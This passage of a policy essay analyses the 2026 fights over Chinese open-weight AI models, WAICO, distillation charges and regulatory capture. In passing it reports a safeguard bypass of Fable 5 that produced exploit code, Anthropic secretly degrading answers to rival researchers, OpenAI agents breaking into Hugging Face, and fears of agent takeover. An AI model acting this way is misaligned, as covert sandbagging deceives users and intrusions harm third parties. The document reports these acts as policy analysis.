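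Fu may still be sincere. The argument that open software is safer because anyone can inspect it has a long history in the West, and many signatories of Mozilla's 2023 statement believed it. It also happened to suit China just after DeepSeek's success, when the best-known open model was Chinese and the most popular closed ones were American.

### WAICO and what China offered

Xi counted the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) among China's public goods. Li Qiang proposed it at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement there on 16 July 2026. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, WAICO is an independent intergovernmental body, based in Shanghai, that will promote international cooperation and the global governance of AI. It is outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's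 *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes, although the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing.

None of the 29 founding members is a Western country. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and ten African countries. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela. Chatham House describes all 29 as countries of the Global South, though the term does not usually include Russia.

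Eight more governments, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed the WAICO agreement at the end of July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from Fudan University's CGAIG. On 6 November the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approved the agreement, making China the first country to ratify it. Three days later Guo Jiakun said WAICO had 38 founding members and that China would keep working to get it running. WAICO has a headquarters city and a membership list, but little track record so far.

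WAICO is less closely tied to open source than some commentators suggest. Zweifel-Keegan lists open-source collaboration among the purposes for which countries signed, and Alex He expects WAICO to support an open-source ecosystem, but the Foreign Ministry's summary of the agreement mentions neither open source nor open models. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI technologies and services among WAICO's objectives, but a cheap closed service could also provide that access.

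Xi's own offers to developing countries were more concrete. Over five years, China will provide 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars. It will work with six international groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, to set up centres for applying AI. It will also let 30 countries use MAZU, a system that uses AI to warn of dangerous weather.

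These commitments are useful but modest. If China divided the five thousand places equally among the more than 130 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, each would get seven or eight a year for five years. Xi did not promise any chips or computing time, but the planning commission's action plan lists access to computing power among its eight areas, so the government at least recognises the need.

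### Access, dependence and influence over rules

Developing countries have good reasons to be interested. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries. In the consultations before a UN meeting on AI in July 2026, governments were the only group to rank help with building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Costigan thinks China's offer to protect poorer countries from exclusion will matter more to their leaders than to people in Washington.

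For countries like these, free weights widen access whatever Beijing's motives are. A university that could never train a large model can adapt one to a local language and keep it. Access improves most where institutions already have computers and skilled staff, so the poorest countries may benefit least unless China or another donor supplies those too.

Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China sees a different purpose. In DigiChina's collection, she calls the popularity of Chinese open models a rare opportunity to "cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack", meaning the chips, cloud services and software that people use with the models. Zweifel-Keegan adds that countries that adapt a Chinese model and build tools around it do free development work for its makers.

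Open weights are a poor way to create dependence. If a ministry dislikes Qwen, it can try an open model from Mistral or OpenAI, perhaps with a few weeks of extra work. It is harder to replace a data centre full of Chinese chips, a long cloud contract, or engineers who have learned only Chinese tools. A free model might lead a government to adopt Chinese chips, cloud services and tools, much as it leads some companies to Alibaba's cloud. But a closed American service gives the customer even less independence, since the seller can raise the price or end access at any time. China's offer would look more like an attempt to create dependence if its new centres supported only Chinese chips and clouds than if they helped countries run models from anywhere.

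China also has an interest in writing the rules. Chatham House argues that Beijing's bid to lead AI governance would lack traction without impressive models that people around the world use. Tanner and colleagues describe China's ambition as "an alternative institutional structure". The conference chair's statement supports this interpretation, since it calls for common standards and for countries to recognise one another's standards. A founding member with most of the expertise, and perhaps most of the money, could greatly influence those standards. However, Schaefer notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance organisations were not particularly successful, and she wants a broader range of countries to join before she believes that this one is gaining traction.

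The bid to write rules is the best supported of these explanations, because WAICO is a governance institution and China has put great diplomatic effort into it. This bid also shows why the capture argument suits Beijing, even though Xi has not used it. If American safety rules mainly protect a few American companies, a government in Africa or Southeast Asia has less reason to copy them and more reason to want a say in rules made elsewhere. Free Chinese models make that case easier to believe, because such a government would have something to lose if the American rules spread.

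Joining WAICO does not commit a country to China's side. Washington has its own group, Pax Silica, which tries to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. It had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica that month and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later.

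## The American fight over Chinese open-weight models in summer 2026

While China was recruiting members for WAICO, American officials were debating whether to let American companies keep using Chinese models. The officials complained mainly that Chinese companies had stolen American technology and that their models were a security risk. The debate had little to do with the safety laws that critics had feared since 2023, but the capture argument soon returned because any limit on Chinese open models would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from cheap competitors.

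### The June shutdown

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had heavy safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners, for finding weaknesses in software before attackers did. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both versions for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department sent the order. Anthropic had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

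Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including Moonshot's older Kimi K2.7, could do the same. It still trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

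Neither the order nor the new classifier would have affected copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. The government was able to stop the closed model while its developer repaired it, but this caused customers around the world to lose the product overnight.

Andrew Ng, who had opposed AI licensing since 2023, took the customers' side in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026). He expected the shutdown to push other countries towards open models that nobody could take away. He was almost as critical of Anthropic, which had restricted the use of Fable 5 to build competing language models. At first the company secretly weakened the model's answers to people doing such research. After complaints, it told users when this happened but kept the restriction. Ng concluded that Anthropic had used safety arguments "to hinder potential competitors". The restriction was a company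 rule, not a law, but it is more concrete evidence of a mixed motive than the critics of 2023 had offered.

Anthropic's response to the order is evidence for the opposite view. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the day the company lost its best product, called the decision mistaken but repeated that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases through a fair and clear legal process. Anthropic had recently proposed that the government block frontier models that failed independent tests, with penalties tied to global revenue. It passes at least part of the test for conviction, because it accepted a power that had just cost it money. But it may also have expected to cope with such a process better than its rivals. In the month before the launch, it had doubled the number of people working on safeguards, which few start-ups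 could do.

### Kimi K3 and the plans to restrict Chinese models

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to release the weights on 27 July. SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026) notes that Alibaba is one of Moonshot's backers. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building what users see on a website). K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5. When the weights came out, Willison found seven providers already offering K3 through OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

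Four days after the announcement, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the administration were again looking for ways to limit such models. Officials had considered four measures the year before:

- The Commerce Department could put Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access to their models without a licence.
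- Security agencies could publish a warning against using Chinese models.
- An executive order could let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The Commerce Department could use its powers over supply chains.

Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation had stopped all four. The executive order would probably have amounted to a ban, because no company can honestly guarantee that a model is secure.

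Diplomacy was another reason for restraint. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. By July some of the officials who had blocked restrictions were gone. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises New York Times reporting that the White House chief of staff and the treasury and commerce secretaries spent weeks discussing whether to intervene. The options included sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. A White House official called talk of a ban "baseless speculation".

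### The distillation charge against Moonshot

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains a second model to produce similar ones. The second model can learn skills that would have cost far more to develop from scratch. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation becomes a legal and political problem when a competitor does it secretly or against the terms of service.

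On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build K3. He said Moonshot had developed a special platform for copying American models on a large scale, and Quartz (2026) reports that he also accused it of acquiring restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said sanctions and the Entity List "will be on the table" in such cases. Kratsios also defended legitimate distillation, which he called vital to open innovation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) points out that this distinction would let the government punish Chinese companies without restricting open-weight models in general.

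The accusation dated back to at least February, when Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its models, according to The Brussels Times' *White House accuses China of clandestinely copying US AI*. *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026) describes an April memo in which Kratsios made a general charge against Chinese companies.

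The dates leave room for doubt about how much Fable contributed to K3. Fable 5 was publicly available for three days in June and again from 1 July, so Moonshot had about 18 days with it before announcing K3. That might be enough to improve particular skills late in training, but it can hardly explain most of the ability of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. Moonshot could have used other American models for longer. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said it was too early to tell whether Chinese companies had copied OpenAI's models to build their recent ones.

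If the charge is true, Anthropic has a grievance, because it would be paying for research that a competitor gave away. But the grievance would be the same if Moonshot had kept K3 closed. The charge, if true, also complicates the claim that open models are catching up by themselves, since a developer that depends on distillation needs others to keep building stronger models.

### The letters of 22 and 24 July

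On the day of Kratsios's accusation, nearly 200 American start-ups urged the administration not to cut off Chinese open models. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* reports that they wrote to President Trump, Kratsios and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, through a new group called the Little Tech Association, and asked for targeted safeguards instead. Suhail Doshi, the founder of the start-up Particle, predicted that a ban would instantly kill hundreds of companies and would be "great for Anthropic".

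Doshi probably exaggerated, since many companies could switch to American open models or pay more. But the extra cost could be serious. At the list prices above, a start-up that spends $30,000 a month on K3's output would pay $100,000 for the same amount from Fable 5. The start-ups were arguing mainly as customers, who gain from cheap models whoever makes them.

Two days later, 25 companies and organisations published a broader letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, shared it in his first post on X. Willison (2026) says in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft shepherded it. Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Andreessen Horowitz were also among the first signatories.

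They begin with the history of open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and some critical work of the US military. They argue that open weights widen access, because a university or small business can adapt an existing model instead of training its own, and can save expensive frontier models for the tasks that need them. Open weights, they say, also increase competition, both among developers and among the companies that sell chips, cloud services and applications. They add that open weights give customers control, because a business that holds the weights can keep its data private, alter the model and avoid dependence on one supplier.

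The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". A developer loses control of the weights on release, and altered copies are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that many people can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, whereas a closed one can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They also argue that if a country relied on a few closed models, each would be a single point of failure, and a few companies would control a critical technology.

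They ask the government to provide computing power for start-ups and researchers, along with shared data and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". On distillation, they want narrow legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying, but no limits on the technique itself.

The economic part of this argument is strong. The part about scrutiny has a weakness, because criminals can use open models too, as Bengio pointed out to Fu Ying in 2025. The June shutdown supported the warning about depending on a few suppliers, since one order to one company took a model away from everyone. But open models can create a similar problem. If thousands of companies build on K3, they all inherit any hidden flaw in it.

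The signatories' stated aim is for the United States to lead in open weights, and they warn that restrictions could drive innovation overseas. Shepard (2026) notes in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that they never mention China or Moonshot. A government could grant all their requests and still keep Chinese models out of federal agencies. Some signatories might welcome that, such as Reflection AI and Arcee AI, American developers of open models that compete directly with Moonshot and Alibaba.

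### Sacks and Lambert on capture

David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, renewed his accusation of regulatory capture the day after K3's announcement, warning in a statement to Axios against "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture". On 19 July he added that the leading closed developers, "already a duopoly" by revenue, wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

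The evidence for this was better than anything critics had produced during the fight over SB 1047. A source close to the administration told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies came to officials every three to five months with an idea for banning open models. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. These accounts are anonymous, and some of the sources may have been involved in the fight themselves. Sacks is also an AI investor. But the accounts describe what the two companies asked for in private, whereas LeCun and Ng had mostly inferred motives from public warnings.

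Sacks's other claim, that K3 showed the harm done by American regulation, is much weaker. No American law required developers to get a licence while Moonshot was building K3. A Chinese company can also release weights regardless of how American law regulates its competitors.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, made a more detailed case in *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026), published a few days before K3 appeared. He calls the campaign over distillation "largely a regulatory capture campaign", led by Anthropic. He accepts that it may have begun with a genuine business concern, but says that Anthropic had published little technical evidence and that all the remedies under discussion would greatly benefit the companies asking for them. He also argues that if Anthropic's models are as dangerous as it says, it should be able to secure its own API, and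 that it had yet to explain why it couldn't.

That last point is unfair as a test of honesty, because a bank can be truthful about what is in its vault and still be robbed. It is stronger as a point about remedies, because a company should do what it can itself before asking the government to remove a competitor. Anthropic strengthened its defences in October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the company made its models' reasoning harder to extract, banned tens of thousands of accounts and said the new measures had cut the reasoning that copiers could collect by 90% to 99%. It also accepted lost revenue and some disruption to honest customers. Sacks suggested that defences like these could reduce the need for government action. The measures support Lambert's view that companies can deal with much of the problem themselves, but they also suggest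 that Anthropic's concern was more than a lobbying device.

Lambert also feared that the government's pre-release reviews would take longer for open models than for closed ones, partly because closed models are easier to secure and partly because their developers lobby better. He thought a ban on strong open models would fail as a safety measure unless China joined it, since criminals could still download such models elsewhere.

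### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei answered in a post that Anthropic published on 27 July, the day Moonshot released K3's weights. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He also rejected a narrower ban on American businesses using Chinese models. He argued that people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so such a ban would protect AI companies from competition without making anyone safer.

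His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression. This danger doesn't depend on whether the models are open, and the worst case might be a model that China trains in secret for its army. He also worried about cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape human control, and he thought open models were potentially riskier than closed ones in these areas.

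Amodei proposed that the United States stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, crack down on smuggling, and deter industrial-scale distillation. He also proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with full exemptions for weaker ones such as those from start-ups and universities. He accepted much of the letter of 24 July but not its claims about safety. He thought broad access might help attackers more than defenders, especially in biology, where a model could perhaps help someone make a virus quickly while a vaccine would take years.

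| Question | Letter of 24 July | Lambert | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ban on open models | Against | Against | Against |
| Covert distillation | Narrow legal and commercial measures | Leave it to the companies | Government action to deter it |
| Safety tests before release | No "premature restrictions" | Fears slower reviews for open models | Mandatory for all sufficiently capable models |
| Chip sales to China | No position | No position | Stop them |

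Amodei's denial is narrower than it appears. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that nobody in Washington was trying to ban open weights as a category. Amodei did reject the proposal officials were discussing, a ban on American use of Chinese models, but he didn't say what form action against distillation should take. Putting Moonshot and DeepSeek on the Entity List for distillation would affect an American start-up in much the same way as a ban. Lambert thinks Anthropic was effectively asking for that. Amodei could have settled the matter by supporting, for example, fines and lawsuits while opposing any measure that cut off models already in use.

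### Would equal tests burden open models more?

The tests in Amodei's plan are the part closest to the rules that critics have attacked since 2023. His exemption for weaker models removes most of the cost problem for small developers. It is harder to settle whether the same test would affect open and closed models in the same way.

Under a hypothetical rule, a developer can release a model if it helps with no more than one in 100 dangerous requests. Two companies have identical models, each of which would help with 20 in 100 without screening. The closed company adds a classifier that stops 98% of those answers, so its model helps with 0.4 in 100 and passes. The other company can't attach a classifier to weights that people download, so its model still helps with 20 in 100 and fails.

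This is not capture if the requests are truly dangerous, because the open model would give attackers more help. DeepSeek accepts the same reasoning in its December policy. A test is unfair if it ignores what people can already do. In June the government ordered Fable 5 offline over abilities that weaker models also had. A reviewer who applied that standard to open models could block nearly all of them without reducing the danger. Comparing each new model with those already available to download would mostly prevent this.

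Delay is harder to prevent. A regulator can't recall an open model after approving it by mistake, so it has good reason to review the model for longer. A competitor with closed models could exploit this caution by raising new doubts whenever a decision was near. Published pass marks and a legal deadline for decisions would limit this tactic, and both are consistent with Anthropic's wish for a clear process. But Amodei doesn't say in his post who would set the pass mark, and that choice could determine whether any strong open model is approved.

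American tests would also affect American open developers more directly than Chinese ones. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests that every model, foreign or American, could have to pass safety tests before entering the American market. This would treat K3 and a Meta model alike inside the United States, but an attacker could still download K3 from a foreign site. Unless China required similar tests, American open developers might lose their place in the market while the strongest open models remained available to criminals. Amodei conceded that effective testing would have to be global and include the Chinese government. Until then, his tests could have much of the effect the capture argument predicts, even if nobody intended it.

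### Who stood to gain

Artzi (2026) complained in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest "from all sides" had largely taken over the debate. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) was similarly sceptical of the 24 July letter.

Nvidia earns money when people run models, largely regardless of who made them. Free models bring in more users, who need chips. Forlini adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia, partly by building their own chips, so companies that run open models could become more important customers. Nvidia would also lose sales under Amodei's first measure. Huang told Axios that excellent open models "should be used", a remark quoted in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. The advice was good for many businesses as well as for Nvidia.

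Other signatories buy models or host them. Replit, which sells a programming service built on other companies' models, told Forlini that Chinese models could put welcome pressure on prices. Later signatories such as Together AI and Fireworks AI sell access to open models and would lose part of their business if the government removed the best ones. Lambert cites a report that in June, before Reflection AI had released any public model, its representative asked officials to exempt open-source models from the new review programme on the basis of their abilities.

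OpenAI and Anthropic had the opposite interest, at least on the surface. Both were preparing to go public, and Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* explains that widespread open models could turn AI into a commodity and squeeze their margins. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* gives Anthropic's valuation in May as $965 billion. Investors who pay that much expect large profits, and a much cheaper competitor makes those profits less certain. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies but said protecting them had never been his goal.

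People with quite different financial interests shared his concern about powerful AI. On 28 July he was among 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, who asked the US government to help develop ways to slow automated AI research if necessary. A slowdown might preserve Anthropic's lead, but it would also hold back the product its valuation depends on.

### Why OpenAI and Google signed

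OpenAI and Google both signed the letter within days of its publication, although a simple account of regulatory capture predicts that companies with closed models will want restrictions on open ones and companies with open models will oppose them. OpenAI signed first, and TechRadar noted at the time that Google had not yet signed. Amazon signed too, although its own researchers' report had led to the June shutdown. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August, but Anthropic was not among them.

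Google has a commercial interest in both open and closed models. It sells its Gemini models as a closed service but releases the smaller Gemma models with open weights. Demis Hassabis said people had downloaded the Gemma models more than 300 million times, according to the trading platform Webull. Google also rents out computers, so it can gain from free models in the same way as Alibaba.

OpenAI's position is harder to explain. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* describes both companies warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models, and the New York Times reported that OpenAI had lobbied for limits on Chinese ones. One explanation is that OpenAI feared government control more than it feared Moonshot, since a government that can ban a Chinese model for security reasons can also delay an American one. OpenAI had needed to work closely with officials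 before it released GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and it had just seen what happened to Fable 5.

Signing may also have been easy for OpenAI, because the letter doesn't oblige anyone to release a model or oppose a particular measure, and a company can always say that the restriction it favours is not "premature". OpenAI continued to call for a national framework without explaining how it would treat open models. But signing did carry some risk, because anyone can now quote the letter against OpenAI if it asks for a ban.

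The two companies also disagreed about ordinary safety rules. Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue developers for violations. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. If strict safety rules were mainly a way for closed developers to keep out competitors, OpenAI should have wanted the stricter bill. The charge of regulatory capture therefore has to be made against a particular company over a particular measure. It fits the reported lobbying against Chinese models much better than it fits closed-model companies' positions on safety tests.

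### What the administration did

In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) thought some Chinese technology companies seemed certain to end up on the Entity List. But the administration backed off after the protests from Silicon Valley and did not impose the restrictions. In early August it settled on a voluntary framework under which developers can submit closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that nothing in the framework restricts open models after their release. Chan, the Brookings analyst, told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

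The capture argument prevailed in Washington, with help from some of the world's richest companies. According to the New York Times, executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta had worked out their case against restrictions in private messages and calls. Wei and colleagues define capture to include industry influence that keeps rules weak, so the winning side deserves the same suspicion as the losing one. The result was probably defensible, because British and American government testers had found K3 well behind other frontier models at cyberattacks, but it would be harder to defend for a more dangerous model.

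Politicians continued to press for narrower limits. In a letter to Lutnick published on 29 July, Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, worried about American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models (Senator Cotton's office, 2026). He wanted customers abroad to build on American ones, "where we can set standards, norms, and dependencies". Some analysts attribute a similar plan to Beijing. In October two members of the House introduced a bill to stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them, and the Senate's draft defence bill contained a similar rule for the Pentagon. As Zhou points out, even these limits could discourage companies that sell to the government from using Chinese models at all.

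The administration did act on chips, the first of Amodei's three measures. On 16 November it issued rules to stop Chinese companies from getting round export controls by renting advanced American chips in other countries. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that foreign data centres serving Chinese companies must now identify the final users, and that chip sales to five countries, including Thailand, need additional licences. The rules may slow Moonshot's next model, but they also strengthen one of its reasons for releasing weights by worsening its chip shortage.

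## How Chinese media and founders used the American argument in 2026

During the fight over Kimi K3, Chinese commentators could cite well-known Americans who thought that limits on open models would protect OpenAI and Anthropic. At least five Chinese outlets used this argument between late July and mid-September 2026: People's Daily, the official newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee; Global Times, its more aggressive sister tabloid; Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV; Science and Technology Daily, an official science newspaper; and Guancha, a privately owned nationalist commentary site in Shanghai.

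### The July commentaries

Guancha published first, on 23 July, the day after Kratsios accused Moonshot of distillation. Its *美国为什么想封禁中国开源AI* (2026) asked whether the United States was giving up open technology for protectionism. It gave a commercial explanation, arguing that the best American models cost so much to train that their developers must keep them scarce to make a profit, and that a nearly equal open model destroys that scarcity. It cited the American venture capitalist Bill Gurley, who had criticised lobbyists for presenting ordinary competition as a security threat, and unnamed former Trump advisers who expected a few closed-model companies to gain most from restrictions.

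Up to this point, Guancha had summarized the American argument fairly. It conceded that safety was a real problem, though one that could also serve vested interests. But it then traced American policy to the rationalists, an online community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Guancha accused them of demanding a pause for open models while keeping quiet about closed ones. Yudkowsky has in fact called for a worldwide halt to training the most powerful models, including closed American ones. People who want to shut down OpenAI as well as Moonshot are unlikely to be part of a plan to enrich OpenAI.

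Guancha also asked why, if AI is so dangerous, Americans mostly discuss restricting their competitors and not everyone. That was a reasonable challenge to officials who were considering sanctions on Chinese companies, although their government had forced Anthropic's best model offline in June.

Two days later the Global Times took up the open letter that Nvidia and other companies had published on 24 July. Su (2026), in *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, quoted their warning that premature restrictions would "stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". Su acknowledged that the companies wanted the United States to lead, but she left out their admission that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and their distinction between legitimate distillation and unlawful copying. Leaving out that distinction suited her argument, because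 she went on to describe the charge against Moonshot as the politicisation of a normal technique. The signatories agreed that the technique was normal, but they wanted legal action against companies that abused it.

The state news agency Xinhua published a fuller account, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), less than two hours after Su's article. It included both the risks and the distinction. It also listed OpenAI as a signatory, whereas Su had written that OpenAI's executives stayed out.

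Su also cited Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, who said that closed models suit the way "monopolistic capital seeks to advance its interests". This theory differs from Stigler's because, for Shen, closed models serve monopoly regardless of the law. Critics of regulatory capture object to laws that keep competitors out, but not to a company selling a closed model in an open market. Shen's description would also apply to Alibaba, whose Qwen3.7-Max was closed.

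Yuyuan Tantian's more thoughtful commentary of 28 July, *模型开源，力破西方偏见* (2026), asked who should define AI safety. It argued that once officials label a technology a security threat, they can justify export controls, licences or the exclusion of whole countries. This resembles the capture argument, except that the main beneficiary is a government instead of a company. The commentary cited Nvidia's letter and one that nearly 200 American start-ups had sent on 22 July, and claimed that the signatories' choices proved Chinese models had become part of American industry. The start-ups had defended Chinese models by name, but Nvidia and its partners had not mentioned China.

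The rest of the commentary weakens the capture argument. Yuyuan Tantian said that China's support for openness did not mean releasing every capability unconditionally. Citing people who work on AI policy, it suggested that developers could release basic capabilities openly and some advanced ones only partly, and should keep dangerous ones behind access controls. Developers would assess dangerous capabilities before a release and report serious incidents afterwards. The day before, Amodei had proposed mandatory tests for capable models, both open and closed. The proposals differ in detail, but anyone who accepts Yuyuan Tantian's cannot dismiss safety tests as a way to shut out open models.

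### What People's Daily cut from the start-ups' letter

People's Daily used the capture argument on 10 August in *开放共赢是人工智能发展的必由之路* (2026), a column by "He Yin", a pen name for its commentaries on foreign affairs. The column quotes the start-ups' letter twice. The first quotation appears in English in HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*. *近200家美国公司跪求特朗普* (2026), a repost on Sina, one of China's largest web portals, had published a full Chinese translation of the letter, with images of the English pages, two weeks before the column. The table condenses the passages in English.

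| What the start-ups wrote | What People's Daily quoted |
|---|---|
| American leadership depends on having the world's best American open-weight models and on American developers' continued access to open models from anywhere. | American developers need continued use of the open models that exist around the world. |
| Barring American start-ups from models available abroad would stifle competition, entrench today's giants and act as a tax on intelligence, while foreign competitors could still reach the whole world market. | Restrictive measures would stifle competition, entrench existing companies and act as a tax on intelligence, with higher costs and less choice. |

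In the first case, People's Daily left out the beginning of the start-ups' sentence and presented the rest as complete. The start-ups wanted Chinese models, alongside better American ones, as a means to American leadership. The shortened version makes them seem to be asking only for access.

The second quotation, from People's Daily, is closer to the original. It keeps the whole claim about competition and incumbents, and "existing companies" is milder than the "giants" in Sina's translation. But People's Daily replaced a specific ban with the general term "restrictive measures", and it dropped the ending, in which the start-ups worried about losing ground to foreign competitors. Those competitors would include Chinese start-ups building on Kimi K3.

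People's Daily reported that the start-ups clearly opposed limits on American companies' use of Chinese models. The start-ups did oppose a general ban, but they also proposed stricter rules for government, national security and critical infrastructure uses of models developed or controlled by companies under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction. They accepted customer checks and logging for the largest hosted models, and wanted the government to stop model theft. They would also have let the government block a release of weights if it could show that the release was much riskier than hosted access and that no narrower safeguard would work.

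The column also presented the letter as a sign that the global industry broadly recognized Chinese open-source AI. The start-ups were less admiring and wrote that recent Chinese releases showed open distribution had become a competitive strategy.

He Yin then accused "the American side" of zero-sum thinking, overstretching national security and smearing Chinese companies. The phrase about national security echoes Xi's speech in July. The column does not name OpenAI or Anthropic. The start-ups had asked their government not to favour a few American companies, and People's Daily used their words as evidence against that government.

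People's Daily chose the parts of the text that suited a column about the benefits of Chinese openness, as editorial writers elsewhere do, but the result is a misleading account of what the start-ups wanted. Censorship can't explain the cuts, because Sina had already published the full text, including Suhail Doshi's remark that a ban would be great for Anthropic, under a headline about American companies kneeling before Trump.

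Four days later, Science and Technology Daily's *No Barriers Can Stop Open-source AI Tide* (2026) repeated Doshi's prediction that hundreds of companies would fail at once, but left out his remark about Anthropic and who would profit. The reporters, Chen Chunyou and Hu Dingkun, made that point themselves, writing that the push for restrictions seemed meant to slow China's AI and shield American companies from price competition. They also quoted Nvidia's letter on how competition spreads the benefits of AI beyond a few companies.

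The two reporters had some evidence for the point about prices. OpenAI had cut the price of one model by as much as 80% on 30 July, which many observers linked to cheap Chinese models. But the reporters ended by urging Washington to regulate American companies' closed models instead. They had a substantive reason, which was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, but such regulation would also burden the companies that compete with DeepSeek and Moonshot. Anyone who worries about regulatory capture on principle should be as wary of that rule as of one that burdens open models.

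### Amodei's proposal to slow down

The argument gained a new target on 12 September, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because models were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second was the Hugging Face break-in; he feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

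He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some such agreements would be legally difficult without government support.
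3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allowed.

Amodei wanted perhaps an extra year or two for safety research before models reached critical levels of ability, but he was not asking companies to stop training models. None of the three steps is a rule against open weights, though an agreed limit on progress could affect both open and closed developers.

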